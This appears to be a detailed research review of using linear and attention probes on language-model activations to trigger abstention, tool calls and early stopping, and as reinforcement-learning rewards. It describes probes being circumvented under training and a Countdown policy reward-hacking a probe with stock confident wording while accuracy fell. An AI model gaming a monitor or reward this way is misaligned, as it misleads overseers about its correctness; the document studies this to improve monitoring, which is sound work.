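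Adversarial failure involves an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the metric. It is the hardest type to apply to a probe. Read broadly, it covers every case above, because any policy that trains on a reward is such an agent. A blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, similarly objects that the category is too broad, and adds that it is defined by agents while the others are defined by statistics. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and treats the models of 2022 as too weak to do so. Neither term of the gradient requires an intention to mislead. For this reason, when a probe stops working under training, Fel and colleagues call it "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation". A failed probe is therefore poor evidence of a deceptive policy, since ordinary gradient descent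 on a flawed score can produce the same result.

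## Letting the probe decide when to answer, search or stop

A system can use a probe's score to choose whether a model answers, searches or keeps reasoning, without changing the model's weights. Researchers who tried this got useful savings, but they also found that a cutoff chosen on one set of questions can fail badly on another.

### Refusing to answer

Obeso and colleagues used their hallucination probes to decide when models should abstain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When any token's score passed a threshold, the system halted the answer and replied with something like "I don't know". Without monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and answered under 30% of those correctly. Lowering the threshold raised accuracy on the attempted questions but reduced the number of attempts.

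The table shows the effect of a threshold of 0.5 on five models. The last two columns follow from multiplying the published percentages.

| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy on attempts | Right answers per 1,000 questions | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 |
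| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 |

For the largest model, a threshold of 0.5 removed five in six wrong answers, but also more than half of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues estimate that meaningfully reducing hallucination means losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical where users expect help as well as accuracy. At the same threshold, the accuracy of the remaining answers ranged from 11% to 50% across models, so a score of 0.5 is little guide to how far to trust an answer.

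Halting when any single token is flagged suits SimpleQA, where an answer contains about one checkable fact. In a long answer, each additional entity adds another chance of a false alarm. If the threshold wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, each independently, an answer with ten correct entities passes without being halted only 35% of the time.

The model's weights changed slightly in this experiment. The probes came with adapters, which are small trained additions to the weights, and a KL penalty kept the outputs close to the original model's. The penalty worked for Llama-3.1-8B, where a judge model preferred the adapted model's answers 52.8% of the time. Without the penalty, that share was 35.9%, and accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. So fitting a detector can by itself change how the monitored model behaves, if the fitting also adjusts its weights.

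### Searching only when it helps

The system can also look something up when the score is low. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists three earlier systems, CtrlA, UAR and SeaKR, that use internal states to decide when to retrieve documents. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, extended the decision to tools in general, such as calculators and search engines. They ran each task with the tools switched off and labelled it as needing a tool if the model failed. They then fitted a linear probe to the activations at the last token of the prompt. The system uses the probe's prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. If the probe predicts that the model can manage alone, the sentence is "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it is a statement that a tool is needed.

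Averaged over six models, using the probe cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. A prompt telling the models that tools were expensive cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because it suppressed useful calls along with wasteful ones. On hard tasks, accuracy fell by 11.1 points with the prompt and 0.8 with the probe. On Search-o1, a system that searches while it reasons, the probe removed up to 56% of search calls without lowering accuracy.

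Some of this success may come from how obvious the difficulty was. The easy tasks included naming the capital of France, and the hard ones included questions about invented entities and arithmetic in the trillions. The probe also ranked tasks well within the medium level (AUROC 0.83 to 0.91), so it had learned more than the three difficulty levels. Some of that performance could have come from telling one type of task from another.

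In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter, model-specific label, under which a question needed a tool if the model failed at least once in ten unaided attempts. By this label, four models made the wrong choice about calling a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a factual benchmark. The researchers then let a probe overrule two of the models, forcing a call when it predicted need and blocking one when it didn't. For Qwen3-8B, wrong choices fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic but only from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. They attribute the weaker factual signal to the wording of the questions, which reveals little about difficulty, whereas a long arithmetic expression looks hard. These figures count decisions about tools, so they don't show how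 many more final answers were right.

Knowing that a model lacks an answer also doesn't show that a search is worthwhile. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) measured the benefit as the logarithm of the ratio of answer quality with retrieved passages to quality without them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require combining facts, the benefit was negative for more than 30% of questions, meaning the passages made the answer worse. Dado and colleagues fitted a probe on internal states to predict the benefit directly. Retrieving only when their predictors indicated a gain gave better answers than retrieving every time. A probe for P(IK) is the wrong tool for this decision because it estimates whether the model would succeed alone and gives no information about whether the search engine will find anything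 useful.

### Cutting reasoning short

Reasoning models often keep checking their work after they have reached the right answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each long chain of reasoning into chunks that contain a provisional answer and trained a small probe to predict whether that answer was right. During use, the system stops at the first provisional answer that the probe scores above a threshold.

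They tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved 88.6% of them when left to finish. A threshold of 0.9 kept the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and 0.85 gave 88.2% with 24% fewer. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%. Stopping every problem after a fixed number of provisional answers used a similar number of tokens but gave only about 82.5%. *Thought calibration* (2025), which also puts probes on hidden states, reports halving the number of reasoning tokens, with a maximum saving of 60%.

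Comparing a stopping rule only with full reasoning can make it look better than it is, because cutting every chain at the same length also saves tokens. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compared stopping rules with this fixed-length cutoff on Qwen3-8B. They count a question as lost if the model answers it correctly with full reasoning but not with early stopping, and they allowed each rule to lose at most 5% of questions. The table gives the share of tokens saved.

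| Test set | Same token budget for every question | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on provisional answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13.7% | 14.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1% | 18.9% | 26.0% |

The hidden-state probe barely beat a fixed budget on mathematics and did much worse on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The probe was weak, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73 on the two sets, compared with 0.84 for Zhang and colleagues' probe on MATH. Dong and colleagues note that they tested only one linear classifier on one model, and that a stronger classifier may do better. Still, anyone who reports savings from a probe should also report how much a plain token limit would have saved.

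Correctness may also be the wrong thing to predict here. Dong and colleagues trained their better-performing classifier to predict whether stopping would make the model miss a question it would otherwise get right. For example, on a problem the model will never solve, a correctness probe gives each wrong provisional answer a low score, so the system generates the whole chain of reasoning even though stopping early would not have lost a correct answer.

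### Repeated looks and changed questions

A stopping rule checks the probe's score many times in one chain, and each check is another chance to stop on a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues' model produced about seven provisional answers per MATH problem. If all seven were wrong and each independently had a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, the system would stop on a wrong answer 30% of the time (1 − 0.95⁷). Scores within a chain tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but extra candidates still make it more likely that the system picks an answer the probe overrates, as in best-of-N.

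This problem can be solved by recording the highest score each chain in a calibration set reaches and setting the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of those maxima. Only about 5% of new chains from the same source will then ever cross the threshold.

The condition "from the same source" is hard to meet. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a probe's threshold this way, using the school math problems of GSM8K. The probe was meant to halt reasoning on ill-posed questions, such as a word problem with a number missing. On problems similar to GSM8K, it wrongly halted 3% of well-posed questions in one 14-billion-parameter model and 6% in another. On two benchmarks that differed more, it wrongly halted 31% to 41%. On those same two benchmarks, a rule with the same kind of threshold that counted phrases such as "impossible to determine" in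 the written reasoning wrongly halted 3% to 6%. One of the benchmarks is small, but the gap is far too large to be noise on both.

A probe moved to a new dataset can still rank answers well even if its calibration is poor. Zhang and colleagues fitted one probe on logic puzzles and tested it on only 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. It ranked provisional answers about as well as a probe fitted on AIME itself, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80, but its calibration error was 0.31 against 0.10. A threshold of 0.85 carried over from the puzzles would therefore have corresponded to a quite different chance of being correct. *LYNX* (2025) likewise calls fixed thresholds brittle across datasets and sampling temperatures, and derives its threshold from calibration data. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) notes that a rule calibrated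 elsewhere keeps running on a new model or benchmark after its guarantee has lapsed, with no visible sign of failure.

Dong and colleagues measured how often this happens by moving stopping rules between tasks. Their classifier on provisional answers exceeded the 5% limit on lost questions in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks. When they moved it from GSM8K to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, it lost 21.6% of questions. Nearly all the failures came from moving to a task that needs longer reasoning. The fixed token budget, which doesn't adapt to the question, failed in the same number of pairs.

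Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss back under 5% in every pair, but it requires labelled questions from that task. It takes at least 59 to show with 95% confidence that a rule loses less than 5% of questions, even if it loses none in the sample. This is because a rule that loses 5% of questions has a 0.95ⁿ chance of losing none in a sample of n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59.

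### Missing labels and inserted text

Letting the probe decide when to answer makes those labels harder to get. When a system refuses a question, nobody finds out whether the model would have answered correctly, so later recalibration can use only the questions that scored above the threshold.

Suppose a system answers only when a probe's score exceeds 0.5, and the probe scores three groups of questions at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The scores are calibrated at first, but then users start asking about something new, and the model's true success rates become 60%, 40% and 60%. The operator has labels only for the first two groups, because the system refuses the third. Both of their scores are 0.2 too high, so the operator subtracts 0.2 from every score, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The first two scores are now right, but the system still refuses the third group, which the model would answer correctly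 60% of the time. It now also refuses the second group. This is correct for the moment, but if the model's success rate on those questions recovers, the operator will have no labels to detect it. Refitting the probe on answered questions can be worse than shifting the scores, because the new probe has no examples of refused questions and may score them almost arbitrarily.

A deployed system would face this problem, but Obeso and colleagues didn't, because SimpleQA comes with a reference answer for every question. After a search, the missing outcome is what the model would have answered unaided, and after an early stop, it is where the full reasoning would have led. Sun and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues got their labels before deployment by making the models answer without tools. For a running service, Dong and colleagues propose periodically running both the stopping rule and full reasoning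 on a labelled sample of traffic. An operator could audit refusals in a similar way, by letting the model finish a random sample of halted answers out of the user's sight and grading them. The sample has to be random because checking only the answers that scored just below the threshold would leave those with the lowest scores unexamined.

Inserting text, such as a retrieved article or a hint, causes a different problem, because the probe may never have been fitted on activations from that kind of text. The insertion can add real information to the activations as well as noise. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a low probe score makes the model ask a stronger "teacher" model a question. The question alone shifts the hidden state, and the shift is related to whether the model eventually succeeds. But a probe may also respond to the presence of help regardless of its quality. P(IK) partly did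 this when Kadavath and colleagues added hints with faulty reasoning and the scores rose. Sun and colleagues' method inserts a confident sentence that the probe itself selected, such as "I can solve this directly." If a second probe read the activations after that sentence, its score could reflect the first probe's verdict rather than independent evidence.

### Reading a direction and pushing along it

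All the systems above read a score and then act from outside the model, by halting the text, adding words or forcing a token. A researcher can also intervene inside the model by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations as the model generates text, which is called activation steering. If a direction w separates known from unknown answers, one might expect steering along w to make the model behave as if it knew more or knew less.

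Let the push be h′ = h + αw. The quantity inside the probe's sigmoid, w·h + b, rises by α‖w‖² whatever the model does next. Now suppose that another direction, u, determines whether the model calls a tool. Its score u·h changes by

α(u·w) = α‖u‖‖w‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If both have length 1 and cos θ is 0.05, a push of 10 takes the probe from complete uncertainty to near certainty and moves the tool score by only 0.5.

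Cheng and colleagues found roughly this geometry. They fitted one probe to whether a model needed a tool and another to whether it called one. Both worked in many places, but their directions were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token of the question, where the model determines its next word. In most of the model's wrong choices, the first probe was right about whether a tool was needed but the model acted otherwise, often when the probe's score was near 0 or 1. Steering the activations in a suitable direction could change whether the model called a tool.

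They describe this as a gap between knowing and doing, but that claim is stronger than the probes support. A linear probe may be detecting the length of an arithmetic expression, which predicts failure well even if the model never uses it to judge its own ability. The angle between the two directions is also only indirect evidence about steering. On arithmetic, the directions were partly aligned in the middle layers of the Qwen models, and later layers could turn an intervention there into a change in behaviour.

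Some knowledge directions do affect behaviour. Obeso and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ferrando, Lindsey and their colleagues, who found directions that mark whether a model recognizes an entity and causally influence whether it answers or abstains. Intervening on these directions changes the model's willingness to answer but gives it no new facts. Causal influence is harder to test for correctness during reasoning because, as *ChainSearch* (2026) points out, a researcher must find the right token position in a chain that keeps changing, as well as the right layer and component. *ChainSearch* therefore trains small models from scratch on an artificial search task, where every step is known to be on or off a path to the target, and tests interventions at each position.

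Steering also raises the probe's score by construction, so only the model's answers, not the score, can show whether steering helped.

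## The probe score as a reward: one success and one failure

Two 2026 studies used a probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning and got opposite results. In one, a 12-billion-parameter model learned to correct and retract its own false claims. In the other, a half-billion-parameter model learned to write confident reasoning for arithmetic puzzles but got most of them wrong. No gradient passed through the probe in either study, so gradient flow can't explain the difference.

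### Rewarding a model for repairing false claims

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire applied their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards, to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They used a probe mainly because checking claims by web search is too slow and expensive to do millions of times during training, whereas a fitted probe costs very little to run. They estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and that paying Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the same material with web search would have cost about $344,000.

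Gemini did have to label the data for fitting the probes. Gemma wrote long factual answers to about 21,000 prompts, and Gemini extracted nearly five million checkable claims from them. Gemini judged 65% of the claims supported and 23% unsupported, and could not decide on the rest. The researchers then told Gemma that a grader had flagged one of the unsupported claims and asked it to maintain, correct or retract the claim in a short continuation, which Gemini graded. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error, and 73% failed to address it. Its retractions were much better, with 69% withdrawing the right claim.

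They fitted four probes to these labels, all on the activations of the untrained model:

- The localization probe marks which neighbouring tokens belong to the same claim.
- The classification probe estimates whether that claim is false. On held-out claims its AUROC was 0.94.
- The correction probe estimates whether a correction fixes the error without adding a new one.
- The retraction probe estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right claim.

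The localization and classification probes only find claims to work on, while the correction and retraction probes supply the reward. All four use attention to combine activations from many tokens, so none is a plain linear probe. The localization probe is a small four-layer network.

In each training round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. A frozen reader (here the untrained Gemma) processes those answers, and the system flags claims that the classification probe scores at 0.7 or more. For each flagged claim, the policy writes 32 attempted repairs in a separate context. The reader processes these attempts, the matching reward probe scores them, and the update makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

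The reward also depends on several checks that the untrained Gemma makes in words. In outline,

reward = legible × substantive × probe score

where the first two factors are 0 or 1. An attempt earns zero if it is too vague to identify the error, or if it talks about the grader instead of continuing the answer. An illegible or badly formatted attempt earns −0.2. An attempt also earns zero if it doesn't do what it was labelled as doing, for example if a supposed correction only retracts. The researchers limit the probe's score p to the range from 0.1 to 0.95, so the policy gains nothing by pushing it from 0.95 towards 1.

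Retractions have a separate formula because they are easier to get right than corrections:

reward = 0.65 · clip(p − λ, 0.1, 0.95)

Here clip keeps the value between the two limits, and λ is a penalty that starts at zero. After each round, λ rises if retractions make up more than 40% of the attempts and falls if they make up less. This was needed because the policy at first mostly made retractions, which are easier than corrections. After 60 steps, it was successfully retracting 50% of the false claims that the monitor had caught but correcting under 3%, fewer than before training. By step 96 it was correcting 10% and retracting 21%, probably because the growing penalty had pushed it back towards corrections.

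Training ran for 360 steps with a KL penalty. The researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 192 steps, so after the first replacement the penalty limited drift from a more recent policy rather than from the original Gemma.

### Where the 58% comes from

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 held-out prompts. Much of that reduction depends on running the monitor while the policy writes. When the monitor flags a claim, the system leaves the claim in the text and adds the policy's correction after it, and the policy continues from there. The table shows the average number of false claims per answer, calculated from the published results for three training runs.

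| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, no repairs added | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained policy, repairs left in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting repaired claims as resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the reduction in hallucinations comes from leaving repairs in the text. An early correction stops later claims from building on the error, and it also seems to make the model more careful in general. According to Prasad and colleagues, leaving the untrained model's own repairs in the text removed 24.9% of hallucinations. Counting the claims those repairs resolved as well raises the untrained model's reduction to about 31%. The trained policy reaches about 57% with one attempt at each repair and 58% when the system picks the best of 32, so reinforcement learning accounts for roughly 25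 points of the total. Ordinary fine-tuning on the two reward probes' data reached 39% in a single run.

The 10 points from the policy itself are the smallest part but perhaps the most interesting, because training directly rewarded only repairs, yet the policy's first drafts also became more accurate. The number of checkable claims per answer barely changed (63.6 before and 63.4 after), so the policy didn't improve by claiming less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks were mostly flat, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

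As a side effect, training taught the policy to abandon true claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged, because standing by any flagged claim earned zero reward. The untrained model stood by between 29% and 44% of these claims, and the trained policy stood by almost none. The damage was small because there was only about one such claim per answer, and the 58% figure already counts each wrongly abandoned claim as an error. But the damage would have been serious if the monitor had wrongly flagged many more true claims.

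Repairs also derailed the answer in about 3% of cases. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy correctly withdrew a statement about a raid on a logging operation. It later wrongly retracted its claim that the case existed, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

### Did the probes still work afterwards?

On the trained policy's answers, with repairs left in the text, 85% of the claims the monitoring probes flagged were false (a precision of 0.85), and the probes caught 56% of all false claims (a recall of 0.56). Without repairs in the text, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61. The published counts give about 0.90 and 0.62 for the untrained model without repairs, so training reduced both only slightly in that setting. With repairs in the text, recall fell somewhat more, from about 0.62 to 0.56.

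This is encouraging evidence that the probes hold up under ordinary training, but it doesn't test whether they survive optimization, because the reward never depended on escaping detection. The monitoring probes determined which claims the policy had to repair, and the reward came from the other two probes.

Prasad and colleagues ran a more relevant test of the reward probes. They had the trained policy write 32 attempts at each repair, took a majority vote on whether to correct or retract, and used the reward probe to pick the best attempt of the winning kind. They did this once using the frozen reader's activations and once using the trained policy's own. About 55% of the caught false claims ended up fixed or retracted either way. The study describes this as a test on one training run, but its full results list three, and in each the results from the two sets of activations are within a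 percentage point of each other.

The test measured only ranking, so it would have missed a loss of calibration that left the order of the scores unchanged. It was also not very sensitive to changes in ranking. Best-of-32 raised the share of resolved claims from 17% to 31% for the untrained model, but only from 52% to 55% for the trained policy, because most of the trained policy's single attempts were already about as good as the best one the probe could find. If the probe had lost much of its ability to rank attempts, the result might have changed by only a point or two. Measuring AUROC and calibration error on freshly graded repairs, with both sources of activations, would have been more informative.

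In their account of the work, Prasad and colleagues conclude more broadly from the test that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment did not compare the two, because the reward came from a frozen reader and the policy could not have earned more by changing its representations, however easy that might have been.

The policy doesn't seem to have learned wording that the frozen reader overrates. Over the 360 steps, the share of caught claims that Gemini graded as resolved rose from 17% to 52%, with one attempt per claim. If the policy had been exploiting errors in the probe, the reward would have risen without this improvement. The probes also worked well when the researchers used them to select among as many as 256 attempts by the untrained model. The share resolved rose to 34%, compared with 22% when Gemma scored the same attempts in words.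 Gemini's own mistakes are harder to rule out, because the same model with the same prompts both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. The grades therefore can't distinguish a policy that learned to give correct answers from one that learned to give answers Gemini wrongly accepts. The researchers checked samples by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

*Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two of Goodfire's leaders, presents the frozen copy as the key trick and reports their view that such methods probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. Goodfire has since proposed uses that put less pressure on a probe. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) suggests using probes during training to pause runs in which a model is cheating and to find the faulty tasks that encourage it.

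### A nearly perfect probe for arithmetic puzzles

The failure comes from a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown puzzles. Each puzzle gives three or four whole numbers and a target. The model reasons in writing, then gives an equation that must use each number exactly once and equal the target. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. A short program scores each answer 1 if the equation is correct, 0.1 if it is well-formed but wrong, and 0 if there is no equation to read.

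The researchers started with a model that had learned to imitate worked solutions and got 29% of puzzles right. Training it for 100 steps with the checking program as the reward raised this to 55%. They then fitted a linear probe to the trained model's activations at the marker that ends its reasoning, to predict whether the equation that followed would be correct. The probe's AUROC on held-out puzzles was 0.98. Puzzle difficulty explains only part of this result, since the average AUROC among attempts at the same puzzle was 0.93. A version of the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an AUROC of 0.974.

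The probe was useful for choosing among finished attempts. Taking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Resampling until an attempt scored above 0.95, up to a limit of 16, did about as well (67.5%) with an average of 6.3 attempts. When the system answered only if the score was above 0.86, it answered about half the time, and 98% of those answers were right. The model often wrote several answers within one attempt, and using the probe to choose among them raised accuracy from 57.4% to 66.1%, close to the 67.1% that a perfect choice would have reached.

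### The same probe as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then did two training runs of another 100 steps each, with the probe's score as the only reward. The checking program still ran but did not affect training. Run A started from the model that had already trained with the checking program, and run B started from the weaker imitation model.

| Step | Run A: probe score | Run A: program's score | Run B: probe score | Run B: program's score |
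|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A, nothing looked wrong for about 30 steps. Then the probe's score rose sharply and accuracy fell, with the program's score dropping from 0.57 to 0.32 by the end. In run B, the two scores diverged almost immediately. The program's score probably overstates the final models' accuracy, because it seems to include the 0.1 for well-formed wrong answers. On a separate test, the final model from run B got 7.3% of puzzles right. If every other answer earned 0.1, the average would be 0.166, which matches the score logged at step 99. The final model from run A got 23.6% right on that test, down from 55%.

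In run B, the model learned a style. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock wording in each attempt, such as "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps, and claims to have verified the result. At least three of the seven appeared in 15% of attempts by the model trained with the checking program, and in every attempt by the model from run B. Given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, the run B model answered in one attempt with (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

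Before run B, the stock wording was a reasonable sign of success. Its correlation with correctness was 0.32 in the attempts used to study the original model, and the probe presumably picked up some of this when it was fitted. After run B, the correlation was 0.03. This is the template failure from the earlier worked example, in a real model. It also explains why the same probe was so good at selection. Only one in eight of the original model's wrong attempts used three or more of the stock phrases, so selection rarely picked a wrong attempt with that wording, whereas training made such attempts common.

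That account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The stock phrases became more common as the score rose, which does not prove that they raised it. A direct test would be to add the phrases to wrong attempts and measure how the score changes. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose a related test but did not run it. They suggest rewriting correct and incorrect solutions in the same neutral prose, fitting a new probe to the rewritten solutions, and training against that probe.

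They also describe run A as finding a different exploit, rambling and giving many answers. This is less convincing because, according to their appendix, the software that generated attempts for training stopped at the end of the first answer. If run A used it too, later answers could not have earned any reward, and the rambling was a by-product.

The probe's position may partly explain the failure. The probe reads the activations at the end of the reasoning, before the model writes the equation, so nothing in the equation can change the score. This was harmless in the original model, which had usually found the equation by that point. But once the probe's score was the only reward, training had no direct way to favour a correct equation over an incorrect one that followed the same reasoning. P(IK) has the same limitation for the whole answer, as the two-term gradient calculation showed. The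 reward probes in the hallucination study avoided it because they read the entire correction or retraction.

### What "gradient access" means here

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe becomes dangerous in proportion to the policy's "gradient access" to it. Training did not differentiate through the probe, although the phrase suggests it did. A separate copy of the model read each attempt, and the update treated the probe's score like any other reward, so only the text term applied. Their experiments differed in how much the score influenced which attempts the update reinforced.

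The copy was not a frozen reader in the strict sense, however. They call it frozen, but they reloaded it from the latest checkpoint in every round, so changes in the policy's activations did reach the probe a little later. Even so, the update had no systematic reason to favour such changes. Each attempt's reward counts only relative to the others in its group:

A_i = r_i − (1/(G − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

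where G is the number of attempts at the puzzle, r_i is the reward of attempt i, and A_i sets how strongly the update reinforces it. If a change in the activations adds the same amount to every r, it cancels out. Activations could still drift in a helpful direction as a side effect of learning the new style, as Wong and colleagues found in their experiments. The rise to 0.99 may therefore be partly a change in the texts and partly a change in how the reloaded copy encodes them. Scoring the final attempts with the original checkpoint would show how much each contributed.

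Yeung and Ramaswamy do present some evidence from a steering test that training changed the model's internals. They steered the model along the probe's direction at the end of its reasoning, then let it finish its answer. For comparison, they also steered it equally hard along a random direction. They ran the test on the original model and on the final model from run A, using 97 partly finished attempts. The table gives accuracy.

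| Strength of the push | Original model: probe direction | Original model: random direction | After run A: probe direction | After run A: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.639 | 0.253 | 0.211 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.577 | 0.253 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.515 | 0.546 | 0.175 | 0.227 |

They take this to mean that the probe's direction became partly causal, because at strength 1 it beat the random direction by 8 points after training and by only 2 before. The numbers are too noisy to support that, since eight points is about eight attempts out of 97 and the standard error of the difference is around six points. Most of the gap also comes from the random direction doing badly, because pushing along the probe's direction raised accuracy by less than 2 points over no push at all. In another test on the same model, using a different direction related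 to correctness, the random comparison at strength 1 gave 0.258 instead of 0.170, so the baseline alone can move by as much as the effect they report. The test gives little reason to believe that something changed inside the model, though it doesn't rule that out.

### Keeping the checking program in the loop

The failure disappeared when the reward also depended on the truth. Starting from the imitation model again, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the two scores:

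reward = program's score × probe's score

A wrong equation can then get a reward of at most 0.1, however confident the reasoning is. A correct one gets more if the probe scores it above 0.1. After 100 steps, accuracy on the first answer was 61.1%, against 58.3% with the program's score alone as the reward. The difference is not significant when each puzzle counts once (p ≈ 0.18). In another variant, the probe chose the best four of eight attempts in each group, and the program's score was the reward for those four. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not clearly different from 58.3%, though the model wrote about half as many answers per attempt.

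These variants show that training can include a probe without failing, but they show little benefit from the probe. They also need a checking program, which a probe is supposed to replace.

A last proposal uses the probe only to estimate how well an attempt at a puzzle is likely to do. Instead of the average reward in the formula above, the update would subtract the average probe score of the other attempts from the program's score. An attempt can't change what the update subtracts from its own reward, so the policy gains nothing by inflating the probe's score. This follows from the mathematics of policy gradients, but Yeung and Ramaswamy have not yet run the comparison.

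They summarize these results with the rule that outcomes improve as less of the training signal comes from the probe. Their experiments fit another rule equally well, that the checking program must decide what counts as success. The probe failed when it was the only reward, and the checking program decided success in every variant that worked or should work. The hallucination study also fits their rule poorly, because accuracy improved even though no fact-checker contributed to the reward.

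### Why one worked and the other failed

The two studies differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Hallucination study | Countdown study |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Model that reads the text | The untrained model throughout | A copy reloaded from the policy every round |
| Text the reward probe reads | The whole correction or retraction | The reasoning, but not the equation |
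| Other parts of the reward | Checks on legibility and substance, and a target share of retractions | None |
| Examples available to fit the reward probes | About 489,000 corrections and 138,000 retractions | About 6,500 attempts at 406 puzzles |
| Honest option when the model lacks the answer | Retract, for a reward of up to 0.62 | None |
| KL weight | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |

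One candidate explanation is that including a true measure of success in the reward prevents the collapse, and it is the only one that has been tested directly. Multiplying the probe score by the checking program's score prevented it, with the same starting model and number of steps as run B. *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl* describes a third case that fits this explanation. A 4-billion-parameter model rose from 64% to 83% on GSM8K when trained with rewards from internal features and a reward for correct final answers, and a test for cheating found no clear increase. Those figures don't separate the effect of the features from that of the answer reward. The explanation also can't account for the hallucination study's success, because that study's reward included no true measure of success. Gemma's checks covered whether a repair was readable and specific, so a confident,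 specific and false correction would have passed them all.

The checks may still have helped by blocking easier exploits, such as gibberish that scores well, but nobody has tested this by removing them. Adding them to the Countdown reward would probably not have prevented its failure, since the stock phrases are legible.

Goodfire mostly credits the frozen reader for its success, but neither study compared a frozen reader with a live one during training. The Countdown result gives some reason to doubt that freezing the reader was decisive, because the exploit that Yeung and Ramaswamy documented was in the text, where a frozen reader offers no protection. Repeating run B with the original checkpoint as the reader throughout would test this. If the wording fooled the probe, accuracy should collapse again.

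The probes' training data seems a stronger explanation. Gemma's failed corrections outnumbered its successful ones by about five to one, and both kinds came from the same prompt and had the same form. A probe that gave high scores to anything phrased like a correction would have done badly on that data. In Countdown's probe training data, style and correctness went together, so the probe did not have to tell them apart. The closest thing to a test is an earlier version of the hallucination pipeline, in which Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own verbal scores as the reward. The policy came to hallucinate more, which they blame on the judge's poor ability to tell good repairs from bad. So the arrangement around the score was not enough when the score was weak. But this compares a probe with a verbal judge and does not directly test the role of style.

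The last candidate is whether the policy could reach a high score honestly. It could in both studies, but not equally fast. In Countdown, the same imitation model went from 29% to 55% in 100 steps when the checking program was its reward, so it was producing correct solutions that could be reinforced. The stock phrases were quicker to learn, and raised the probe's score in run B from 0.47 to 0.86 in 20 steps. The hallucination policy also took the quick route first, but that route was retraction, which needs no knowledge of the right answer and which the researchers were happy to reward. Both policies may have done the easiest thing that scored well, which was honest in only one of the studies. A fairly easy way to find out would be to let the Countdown model say that it can't solve a puzzle, and fit the probe to reward that when it is true.

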